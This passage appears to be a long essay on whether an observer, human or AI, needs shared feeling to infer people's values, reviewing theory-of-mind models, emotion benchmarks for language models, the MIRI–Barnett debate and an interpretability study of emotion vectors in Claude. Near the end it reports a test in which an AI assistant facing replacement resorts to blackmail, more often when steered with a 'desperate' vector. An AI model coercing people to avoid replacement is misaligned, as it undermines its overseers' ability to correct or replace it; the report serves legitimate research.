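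The observer might not need to understand felt experience even for that. A thermometer maker can calibrate a scale using ice and boiling water without knowing what heat is. An observer could similarly calibrate preferences using the assumption that being burned is bad for the person burned. Nearly everyone avoids hot stoves. If $\beta$ were −1, that would mean that people want to be burned, so an observer who assumes that they don't can conclude that $\beta$ is positive, at least for stoves. As Armstrong insists, someone has to supply the assumption. But people born unable to feel pain know that burns are bad for others, which suggests that an observer can use the assumption without having felt pain.

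### Learning "wants" from examples

Another commenter thought that wanting is an ordinary concept that a learner can pick up just like "doorknob". The commenter imagined a new factory worker following a colleague, Alice, who several times a day remarks that the Big Machine is "flooping" and hits it. The worker gradually notices that flooping usually goes with a certain noise, a loose belt or a gear out of place. Even Alice couldn't decide some borderline cases, but the worker now knows what flooping is. The commenter thought that aliens with plenty of information about humans could similarly learn from a few labelled examples what it means for someone to want a walk, and after enough such lessons, what it means to want something in general. This would work even if the aliens' own motives were nothing like ours, in the commenter's view.

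Armstrong objected that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are observers' interpretations of it. The commenter answered that the proposal didn't conflict with the theorem, which seems correct because the theorem is about unlabelled behaviour. When somebody labels an example "she wants a walk" or "he picked up the wrong tin", the label includes a human judgement about what is a want and what is a mistake. These judgements supply the normative assumptions, and the learner only has to assume the labels are roughly right.

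Armstrong comes close to agreeing in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, where he suggests that an AI system that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. He expects this to come much closer to the right assumptions than other approaches, though not to get them exactly right. Language models have been trained on a great deal of such material, but how much this helps them infer human values is a further question.

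Nothing in this exchange requires the learner to feel anything, but a defender of affective empathy could still say that the people who wrote the labels needed their feelings to do so.

### Models that infer desires from actions

Several research groups have already built normative assumptions into programs. In *Bayesian theory of mind*, an observer starts with beliefs about what people are likely to want and think, and revises them by the rules of probability after seeing what they do. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes the version that Chris Baker and colleagues published in 2017. It assumes that people form sensible beliefs from what they can see and plan sensibly in the light of them. Writing $b$ for someone's beliefs, $d$ for their desires and $a$ for their action, the observer computes

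$$P(b, d \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\,P(b, d)$$

The first term on the right is a planner, often the noisy-rational rule. The second is what the observer expected before seeing the action.

*Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) describes how Baker's team tested the idea with animations of someone walking around a simple map to find a food truck. If a hungry student walks past a Korean truck, looks round a corner, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one, an observer can guess that she was hoping for a third kind of food, even though she never found it.

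de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has a simpler example. Ben takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that Ben wants anchovies and a 98% chance that he wants tuna, and that shoppers who want tuna pick up anchovies 5% of the time. The chance that he really wants anchovies is then

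$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.29$$

so he has more likely made a mistake. The model can conclude this only because someone supplied the 2% and the 5%. Those figures contain the normative assumptions, and an observer could get them by asking shoppers what they had meant to buy.

### Adding emotions

Emotional reactions can help the observer because they often show whether someone got what they wanted. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, give a formula for working back from a facial expression $x$ and an outcome $o$ to the beliefs and desires behind them:

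$$P(b, d \mid x, o) \propto P(b, d) \sum_{e} P(x \mid e)\,P(e \mid b, d, o)$$

For each emotion $e$, the observer estimates how likely someone with these beliefs and desires would be to feel it after this outcome, and how likely the emotion would be to produce this expression. The observer then adds up the results to account for every emotion the person might be feeling, and doesn't have to feel any of them to do so.

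In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, participants read about someone who puts white powder in a colleague's coffee, sees the colleague live or die, and reacts, for instance with surprise. If the colleague dies and the person looks surprised, they probably thought the powder was sugar. Participants judged what the person had believed and whether they had meant harm, and a Bayesian model closely matched their judgements.

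A smile at the sight of cake could also help decide whether $\beta$ is 1 or −1. But a smile is behaviour too, so the observer must assume that it usually means the person is getting what they want. That assumption is not equally safe everywhere. Ong and colleagues note that people from different cultures read faces differently. *What Do You Care About* (2023) proposes a formal method for inferring someone's values from their emotional expressions, but leaves to future work how to infer which values matter more to them, which is most of the problem in the case of the man on dialysis.

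The most detailed of these models is in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023). It predicts what observers expect players to feel in a British game show. Two players, Arthur and Bella, each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money, say $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model works in three steps.

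1. It infers from Arthur's choice how much he cares about money, about not ending up worse off than Bella, about not taking more than his share, and about what viewers will think of him. It also infers what he expected Bella to do. The planner is the noisy-rational rule.
2. It compares the result with what Arthur wanted, what he expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
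3. It turns these comparisons into predictions of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief. The researchers didn't write definitions of the emotions. The model learned them from the judgements of 554 people.

The researchers then tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The model scored 0.854 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.762 when they stopped it from using the player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected, and 0.663 when they removed everything but money. So to predict emotions as people do, the model had to infer what the players cared about, including things other than money.

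In this model, envy is a weighted sum of numbers. It doesn't draw the program's attention or change its priorities, so it isn't functional affect in any useful sense. The model therefore shows that a program can learn human assumptions about emotions from human judgements without sharing the emotions.

The model's agreement with observers doesn't show that its assumptions are true. Houlihan and colleagues say that they tested agreement with observers, not accuracy about what players feel. *Knowledge-based Emotion Recognition using Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about a related model that combines facial expressions with context. Observers thought that an invented player described as an engineer would mind being taken advantage of more than one described as a city councilman, so the model predicted that the engineer would feel more envy. The observers knew only each man's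 face and job, so the model had learned to reproduce their stereotypes. If people systematically misjudge someone, a system trained on their judgements will tend to do the same.

### From one value to another

Inferring values from behaviour also misses values a person has never had occasion to act on, which de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. You would presumably hate to find a scorpion in your bedroom, but you may never have done anything that shows it. A more capable system can bring about more outcomes that nobody has ever reacted to.

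Statistics can fill some of the gaps, as when Spotify recommends a band that a listener has never heard. They work less well for very personal circumstances and not at all for events without precedent. Yet people seem able to infer what others want even in such cases. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health, which the cousin surely values.

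The general idea is that people value many things because they lead to other things. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is what the person values in $o$ for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that they expect $o$ to make to some other outcome $x_i$ that they care about. Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that having flu would be worth −100 to her compared with not having it. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If a sore arm is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 4 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and she would have no reason to bother.

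An observer can also work backwards from Miriam's vaccination to her dislike of flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this inference because a single reward function records how much Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. The reason often matters because it determines, for instance, whether a neighbour's offer to drive would change the mind of the man on dialysis.

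This method needs an assumption about planning too. Miriam may have been vaccinated because her employer insisted, so an observer who concludes that she fears flu is assuming she had the usual reason. False beliefs also make values harder to infer. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a system should help someone to smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The smoker presumably wouldn't still value smoking on reflection, so the answer would be no, but the observer then has to predict what the smoker would want after learning the truth.

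The chain of reasons also has to end somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume, who wrote that a man may exercise for his health and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. To predict Miriam's choices, an observer needs to know only that the chain stops at pain and roughly how much pain counts for her, and people can tell the observer both. A defender of affective empathy might say that feeling is still necessary, since an observer who has never suffered has no way to understand why the chain stops there, but predicting her choices doesn't require that understanding.

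The scorpion is an easy case because almost nobody has a reason to want it. Cases where two basic values conflict are harder. Nearly everyone values both staying alive and living as they choose, and the formula doesn't determine how much of one a particular person would give up for the other.

### Do learned assumptions hold in unfamiliar cases?

Assumptions that a system learns from human judgements may hold only in the kinds of cases people judged. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong gives the example of programmers training a system to detect clickbait. They collect headlines that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read, and adjust the system until its answers look right. At each step they use their own sense of what readers want, although it may feel to them like ordinary debugging. Armstrong expects the system to do badly on new kinds of material, because it has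 copied the programmers' verdicts without having whatever produced them.

This is a prediction, and he offers no experiment to support it. Better theory may at least show where to be careful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible for an AI system in a new situation when its past behaviour is consistent with several different beliefs about how the world works. For some kinds of change, the paper gives guaranteed limits on what the system will do. An observer could apply the same approach to a person, and ask them whenever the remaining possibilities differ in ways that matter.

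Having a human mind doesn't guarantee accurate inferences in unfamiliar cases either. Armstrong acknowledges that when people applied the empathy module to the weather, they ended up believing in gods. Even families can misjudge a relative's depression.

Still, human observers have the advantage that they can predict other people's reactions from their own. If a new drug has a side effect that nobody has described, a doctor who takes the drug will probably react much as her patients do, because her body and brain work like theirs. A system that has learned only from past judgements has no reactions of its own to go by. Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, may have had the same problem when they watched silent clips of accidents.

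But the doctor's advantage comes from being built like her patients, not from feeling something because they feel it. She would learn as much by taking the drug alone in her office, and a system without feelings could learn the same thing by asking her what the drug was like. Both would then know only how one more person reacted, which leaves open whether the man on dialysis would put up with the side effect to have another summer in his garden.

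## How far can text take a system that has never felt anything?

The doctor who takes a new drug can describe its effects to a system with no reactions of its own, and people have been writing down reports like this for centuries. Large language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including diaries, novels, court judgments and arguments between strangers. They may or may not have functional affect, but training them doesn't require hurting, starving or bereaving them, so their judgements of people are the best evidence so far of what a mind can learn about feelings and values mostly from words.

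### What people write down and what they leave out

You can't tell from a recording of a man eating cake every evening whether he loves cake or keeps failing to give it up, because behaviour alone fits any set of values. A letter to a friend might settle it, if he writes that he ate cake again and wishes he hadn't bought it. People constantly write about what they care about and why, and call some of their own choices mistakes. Such remarks supply the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks, much as labelled examples do.

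Predicting text also rewards a model for working out what the writer cares about. Suppose a woman tells an advice column that her brother wants to sell their late mother's house, and that she has started driving past it at night. Her next paragraph will probably be about the price if she needs the money, and about something else if she can't bear the thought of strangers in the kitchen. The driving at night makes the second case more likely. A model that can tell these cases apart will predict better. This is Hubinger's argument that prediction requires understanding, applied to text.

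Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people write, which isn't always what they value. If men with kidney failure usually write "I'm fine", that is the correct prediction. Novels help because a novelist can describe what a character is thinking while he says he's fine, but the novelist is also guessing what such a man would think.

Much is never written down. People seldom mention what everyone around them can see, which is presumably why Bedny's blind participants missed some facts about colour. Many people also write very little. An 84-year-old gardener may leave only some seed orders and a signature on a consent form, while a young man with strong opinions about video games may leave a million words. People who do write about their lives leave out what embarrasses them, or describe the person they would like to be.

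A defender of affective empathy can reply that a model trained on text depends on the feelings of the people who wrote it. This is partly true, but writers draw on feelings in different ways. A patient who writes that dialysis leaves her too tired to lift her grandson had to feel tired, but she didn't have to share anyone else's feelings. A novelist who invents such a patient may well have used affective empathy. Because text contains both kinds of writing in unknown proportions, a model's success can show whether the learner has to share feelings, but not whether humans could have produced the text without sharing them.

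### Tests with an answer key

Psychologists test how well people understand emotions with short stories and multiple-choice questions. In one story, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the reader must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests of this kind to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people on whom the designers first tried the tests.

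Only two of the five tests are about what somebody feels. The models scored 78% and 85% on those two, and people scored 60% and 67%. The other three are about how best to handle an emotion, for example whether to cancel a meeting to comfort a colleague who has just lost his job.

How impressive this is depends on where the correct answers come from. "Relief" is correct for Alfonso because appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from how people judge events in light of what they want, and that people feel relief when something unwelcome ends. For another of the tests, a panel of experts chose the answers. But Alfonso is fictional, so nobody can check the answer with him, and a real person in his position might feel regret, perhaps because the supervisor had promised him a promotion. High scores therefore show that a model knows what people generally feel, just as the surrogates in the stroke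 study knew what patients generally want. One would expect a system trained on the writing of millions of people to be good at that.

The models may also have seen the questions before, since the full question lists for three of the tests are online. A second experiment by Schlegel and colleagues partly addresses this concern. They had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and an answer key, and gave both the old and new versions to 467 people. The new tests were about as hard as the old ones overall, and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other (correlation of 0.46). So ChatGPT-4 could do more than repeat memorised answers, though it still hadn't judged a real person.

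Those models are now well out of date. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5, on feelings that people state and feelings that they hide. In one of the harder items, Mary catches her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. After he makes an excuse, she remarks how happily he and his ex are chatting and asks if he would like her to keep out of the way. The model has to pick Mary's emotion from a list of 62, and experts had settled on dissatisfaction or anger.

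In English, GPT-5 matched the experts on 60% of the items with openly expressed feelings but only 32% of those with hidden ones. In Chinese the drop was smaller, from 67% to 58%. The researchers had chosen the list of emotions partly to suit Chinese, so translation might explain some of the difference. The scoring was also strict, with no credit for choosing an emotion close to the right one. Still, all nine models did worse with hidden feelings in both languages, and they often mistook quiet resistance for hurt. This matters for judging values because the man who says "I'm fine" is also hiding something.

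### Checking with the person who had the feeling

A fairer test of accuracy compares guesses about a person's emotions with that person's own report. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 true stories of recent emotional events, each about 100 words long, and had the storytellers mark which emotions they had felt. Five strangers read each of 500 of the stories and guessed which emotions the storyteller had marked. Six language models did the same, the strongest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers scored each guess with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the guess includes most of the emotions the storyteller marked and few others.

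For negative emotions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.63, while the human readers scored 0.56. For positive emotions, the human readers did better when the researchers averaged the scores story by story (0.62, against 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude), but the two models roughly matched them with other averaging methods. The models tended to miss that someone had felt hopeful, grateful or inspired.

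Sun and colleagues also had the models describe how the storyteller must have seen the situation before guessing the emotions, which made their guesses about negative emotions worse. The researchers noticed that these descriptions often used exaggerated emotional language, which may have skewed the guesses. When the models instead received the storyteller's own account of how they saw the situation, they were better at predicting the storyteller's other judgements, such as how much control the storyteller felt they had. This fits Eyal and colleagues' experiments, in which asking people worked better than imagining their perspective.

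*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test with 729 social media posts whose writers had marked the emotions they expressed. Five models from 2023 and 2024 scored 0.40 on the F1 measure. Human readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these scored 0.28.

The models' advantage here is smaller than it looks. When a model named an emotion, it was right 38% of the time on average, the same as human readers who resembled the author. The models scored higher because they found half of the emotions the authors had marked, while those readers found 29%. That gap may only mean that the readers ticked fewer boxes. For grief, sadness and curiosity, they did as well as the models or better.

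Even so, these two studies are some evidence against the claim that accurate judgement requires affective empathy. The human readers could share the writers' feelings, and Sun and colleagues had told theirs to imagine themselves in the storyteller's place, yet overall they did no better than models with no experience of their own. But the readers and the models had only a few sentences to go on, and a friend who had seen the storyteller's face and known her for ten years might have judged more accurately than any of them.

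### Sounding empathic

Readers can prefer an AI's replies even if the AI is wrong about the person it is replying to. Newspapers often report that AI is "more empathic than doctors", usually on the basis of such preferences. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. Readers gave replies from three language models average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies from human writers with a background in psychology. The paper also cites a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI.

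The researchers then labelled each part of each reply by what it did, such as restating the problem, validating a feeling or giving advice. Between 83% and 90% of the models' replies followed a single template, restating and validating first, then giving advice and information. In a second sample, with newer models, 60% to 83% of replies followed it. Human replies varied much more. Of the people who had replied voluntarily on Reddit, 68% mentioned a similar experience of their own, which the models in the first sample never did.

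A reply that follows this template can please a reader without being specific to that reader. "You've been carrying this for a long time, and it makes sense that you're exhausted" would suit the man on dialysis whether he wanted to stop treatment or continue. The models also rarely asked about the person's feelings or situation. GPT-4 Turbo did so in about 6% of its replies, and Qwen 2.5 in about 1%. Somebody who wanted to find out what the man cared about would have to ask him, although these were single replies rather than conversations.

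*HEART* (2026) used longer exchanges, in which raters chose between two possible next messages to a person in distress. They preferred the model's message 46.8% of the time and the human one 35.8%, and called the rest a tie. The company Hippocratic AI helped write the study, and its model came second in the ranking. The raters were onlookers, and nobody asked the distressed person whether they felt understood. As *HEART* acknowledges, the study therefore measured whether a message sounded empathic to a third party.

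Longer replies also tend to get higher empathy ratings whatever they contain, according to research described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Raters disagree about which models sound empathic. *HEART* ranks GPT-5 first, but in Lv and colleagues' study, raters who had a preference almost always chose the Chinese model Kimi K2's English replies over GPT-5's. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at identifying emotions in English and at related tasks such as judging how serious a crisis was.

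Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, found the opposite mismatch in people. The 968 participants, who comforted a language model playing someone in trouble, reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. Personalised coaching helped them express it. Ratings of warmth are therefore a poor guide to whether someone feels empathy, and they are also a poor guide to accuracy if a model can sound empathic while misjudging what someone feels.

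Psychological tests designed for people don't help much either. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that large models beat people, including psychology students, on tests of cognitive empathy but scored lower on affective empathy. Tests of affective empathy mostly ask people how they react to others' feelings. A model's answer to such a question is just more text, so its score, high or low, is weak evidence of whether it shares anyone's feelings.

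### Predicting one person's answers

We learn little about what someone values from knowing that they are sad, and somewhat more from knowing their attitudes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated each of 1,052 Americans by giving a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with that person. Each simulation then predicted the person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion.

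*Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives the simulations' score as 85% and points out that this isn't the share of answers they got right. The participants took the survey again two weeks later and didn't always agree with themselves, so the researchers used that as the yardstick:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{simulation's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their earlier self}}$$

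If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of their answers. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70%, which would be 56% of answers on the same assumption. Two hours of conversation therefore added about 15 points, and simulations reached most of the 85% score without it.

A predictor can match a person's answers more often than the person matches their own, though. Suppose a man has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. If he answers twice, his answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Someone who knew his real view would match his answer 90% of the time, giving a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 110%. A score of 85% can therefore leave more than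 15 percentage points of room for improvement.

Later studies of such "digital twins" have been less encouraging about how well they match individuals. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes two ways of scoring twins, which can give very different results. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answers are to the person's, while correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers. If every twin gives the most popular answer, the twins can score well on accuracy without reflecting any differences between people.

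In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported 19 preregistered studies that compared people with their "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2. The earlier answers helped the twins rank people relative to one another, but barely helped them predict anyone's exact answer.

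This doesn't flatly contradict Park and colleagues, who used interviews instead of questionnaires and whose measure gives credit for popular answers. But it suggests that the models capture much more about people in general than about a particular individual. Statistical predictors of patients' treatment wishes have the same weakness.

Predicting a person's attitudes is also not enough to infer their values. One question in the General Social Survey is whether doctors should be allowed to end the life of an incurably ill patient who requests it. A simulation might correctly predict that the man on dialysis would answer yes, but that answer is his opinion about a law. It doesn't establish whether he wants to stop his own treatment this spring.

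### What a conversation gives away

People tell chatbots things they would never put in a survey, so a chat log could be rich evidence of what an individual cares about. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations between people and models on subjects such as money, friends and politics. At each turn, the participants compared the model's reply with a revised version and with one they had written themselves. Eleven other models then guessed which replies each participant preferred.

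The best of the eleven models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the eleven tended to rank the replies in the wrong order. All eleven were better at describing what a reply had done than at judging what the person had wanted it to do. People may not find the task any easier, since three human judges scored between 50% and 72% in a small trial with seven of the conversations.

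The kind of reply a person wants is a passing preference, but it is the sort of evidence an observer would need to infer her values. Someone who keeps brushing aside practical advice about her mother's care may value being a good daughter more than saving time. If models often misread which reply she wanted, they will also have trouble inferring what she values.

Chat logs also cover some parts of a person's life much more than others. A man who uses a chatbot only to check the potassium in his food gives it no reason to consider his garden. His doctor noticed that he had stopped talking about the garden because he used to talk about it all the time. He never mentioned it to the chatbot, so the chatbot can't detect the change. It could ask him about other parts of his life, which would probably improve its accuracy more than many more messages about potassium.

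### Whom the models misread

An average score can hide large differences between people. In *AttuneBench*, the models tracked the moods of participants with a mental health diagnosis much less accurately than those of the others (0.20 against 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for near misses). All eleven models showed this gap, but the study had only eleven participants, five with a diagnosis, so two or three people who were hard to read could have produced it. Peng and colleagues had a much larger sample, and their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

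One explanation is that these people resemble those who write most of the text. Another is that a model falls back on stereotypes when it has little information about someone. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four models the same true stories but changed the stated age, gender and culture of the storyteller. This changed the emotions the models predicted. For example, they predicted weaker emotions when told that the storyteller came from a Confucian culture. Some of these shifts matched known differences between groups, but others didn't, particularly those for Confucian cultures.

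Even a shift that is right on average can be wrong about the individual. A label added afterwards can't have changed what the storyteller felt. Labels also seem to help the models little. Li and colleagues told their models the writers' demographic details and saw only a slight improvement, and most models in *AttuneBench* gained nothing from seeing a participant's psychological profile. Similarity to the writer did help the human readers in Li and colleagues' study, and either simulation or familiarity with similar people could explain why.

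### Where a missing body shows

If a lack of experience limits what a system can learn from text, the limits should be clearest for things that people know through their bodies. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that thousands of people had given in earlier studies. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered the senses, including how far people experience the thing through smell, touch or sensations inside the body. A third group covered how much people use their hands, feet or other parts of the body in dealing with it.

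The models' ratings were closest to people's for qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less close for sensory qualities, and least close for bodily action. Models that had also trained on images matched people's visual ratings more closely, which suggests that the gaps come at least partly from missing kinds of data.

Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, had trouble judging how painful an accident was when nobody had described it to them. Text seems to leave a language model with similar gaps, but in more areas.

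For judging values, though, the results are fairly encouraging. The models could learn from text how pleasant or unpleasant something is, which bears more directly on what people want than which muscles they use to deal with it. But the test used words and average ratings. A model could correctly rate cramp as very unpleasant and still be wrong about how four hours of it, three times a week, would affect one man's wish to go on. The patient's own description could correct that mistake, if somebody asked for it.

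### Would it matter if a machine knew?

Researchers who worry about AI have argued about what all this knowledge is worth. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction, had long stressed how hard it is to spell out what people value. In a 2007 essay, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes. You wish for your mother to be far from a burning building, and the machine makes the gas main explode, which throws her body clear. He argued that any wish short enough to write down leaves out most of what the wisher cares about.

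In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had weakened this worry. GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as well as most people, and it would certainly infer that you wanted your mother alive. Anyone could describe an outcome to it and ask how good that outcome was. Barnett concluded that developers now had a workable statement of human values, which MIRI's writings had implied would be very hard to get. He complained that MIRI's researchers hadn't become more hopeful when this part of the problem turned out to be easier than they had suggested. He wasn't accusing them of predicting that AI would never understand people.

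Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied that Barnett had misread the worry. They had always expected a capable AI to learn what people value, because this would help it predict them. The difficulty was making the AI want the same things. Bensinger had made this argument in his 2013 post *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care*. On this view, GPT-4's good answers are evidence of how it understands the world, but provide very little evidence of what a more powerful system would try to achieve.

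Much then depends on whether developers can use a system that knows human values to train another to act on them. For example, they could have a language model score the other system's plans and reward the ones it rates as good. Critics argue that the model can be reliable about ordinary plans but wrong about the strange ones that a very capable system would come up with. Training would then favour bad plans that the model mistakenly rated as good. If the critics are right, accuracy matters to the dispute after all, because the model would have to be right about cases unlike any that people have written about. Armstrong expected assumptions copied from human verdicts to fail in such cases.

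Barnett's evidence is also mostly about what nearly everyone values. A model that knows people want their mothers to survive a fire may still be unable to tell which of two replies a particular user would prefer. Barnett's argument doesn't depend on knowledge of individual preferences, since a machine that respected only the most widely shared values would already be much safer than the one in Yudkowsky's essay. But a machine making decisions for a man who can no longer speak would have to know what he in particular would want.

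Neither side thinks an AI would have to share people's feelings to find out what they want. Shared feeling also wouldn't by itself resolve MIRI's worry about whether an AI would care, since people who feel someone else's distress sometimes help and sometimes just leave.

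## Could an AI use a working counterpart of affective empathy?

The language models that guessed strangers' emotions about as well as human readers had no injuries or bereavements of their own to draw on, but they might still contain something that functions like a shared feeling. A doctor's unease when her patient stops mentioning his garden can direct her attention, as Halpern argues, and the strength of that unease may also give her a rough idea of how much the garden matters to him. An AI system might have a state with both effects, whether or not it felt anything.

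Such a state could reuse machinery that the system already has. An agent that makes choices needs some way to evaluate situations. Write $V_{\text{self}}(s)$ for how good a situation $s$ is for the agent. It can estimate how good $s$ would be for somebody else by running the same evaluation and then correcting the result:

$$V_{\text{other}}(s) \approx V_{\text{self}}(s) + c(s)$$

where $c(s)$ is the correction for how the two of them differ. This is simulation theory applied to values. It saves a lot of work if they are alike, because the agent then has to learn only the differences. If they are very unlike each other, the correction contains nearly everything and the agent might as well start from scratch.

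An agent's evaluation of another person's situation counts as affective empathy only if it also affects the agent somewhat as its own situation would. A system could have such states without using them to make judgments about other people, or use them without making those judgments more accurate.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

The best evidence that an AI system has such states comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic looked for them in its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A vector is a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers can measure how strongly the model's activations point in that direction.

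To find a vector for each of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", the researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character with that emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its close synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what people did, said and thought. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations. The vector for an emotion $e$ is

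$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

where $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over stories about that emotion and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors responded to a text's meaning as well as its wording. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers varied only the stated amount. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

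The vectors also formed a map much like psychologists' maps of human emotions. The researchers had human ratings of pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal) for 45 of the emotions. The dimension along which the vectors varied most correlated closely with the pleasantness ratings (r = 0.81), and the next correlated fairly well with the intensity ratings (r = 0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar map. A system could have a good map of emotions and use it only to label them.

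They next tested whether the vectors do anything else. They had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (r = −0.74).

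The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been winning half of its comparisons would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The vectors most closely associated with the model's preferences also tended to change those preferences most (r = 0.85 across the 35 vectors tried).

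Part of this effect may come from confusion. When the researchers steered the model at the same strength, 0.5, and asked it to describe the fraud, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. But much weaker steering also changed the model's behavior. In a test where an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it, adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. These states therefore influence behavior as well as label emotions, which makes them a reasonable example of functional affect.

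Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the model has any subjective experience.

### Whose emotion is it?

Affective empathy would also require the model to use these states for other people. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the one in a good reply. In one, the user's boss has fired them without warning after fifteen years. A vector's activity at the end of the user's message barely predicted its activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user was feeling.

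The model therefore doesn't simply copy the user's mood, as another version of the Tylenol message shows more clearly. The user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. When the dose is 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes more active, although the user sounds happy. This is more useful than copying the user's mood, because someone who has taken an overdose would presumably be terrified to learn what it could do.

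In a larger experiment that separated the speakers more carefully, the researchers had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI and assigned each an emotion at random, so that an excited person might be talking to a melancholy AI. They then found the vectors the model used to represent each speaker's emotion during the person's turns and during the AI's turns. The vector for the person's fear during the person's turns was nearly the same as the vector for the AI's fear during the AI's turns. But during the AI's turns, the model represented the person's fear with a different, almost unrelated vector. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the person and the AI with characters called Person 1 and Person 2.

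So the model has one set of emotion vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. Self and other share a representation, since the model uses the same "afraid" vector for the user when the user is speaking and for Claude when Claude is speaking. During Claude's turn, the model tracks the user's fear separately, using the second set.

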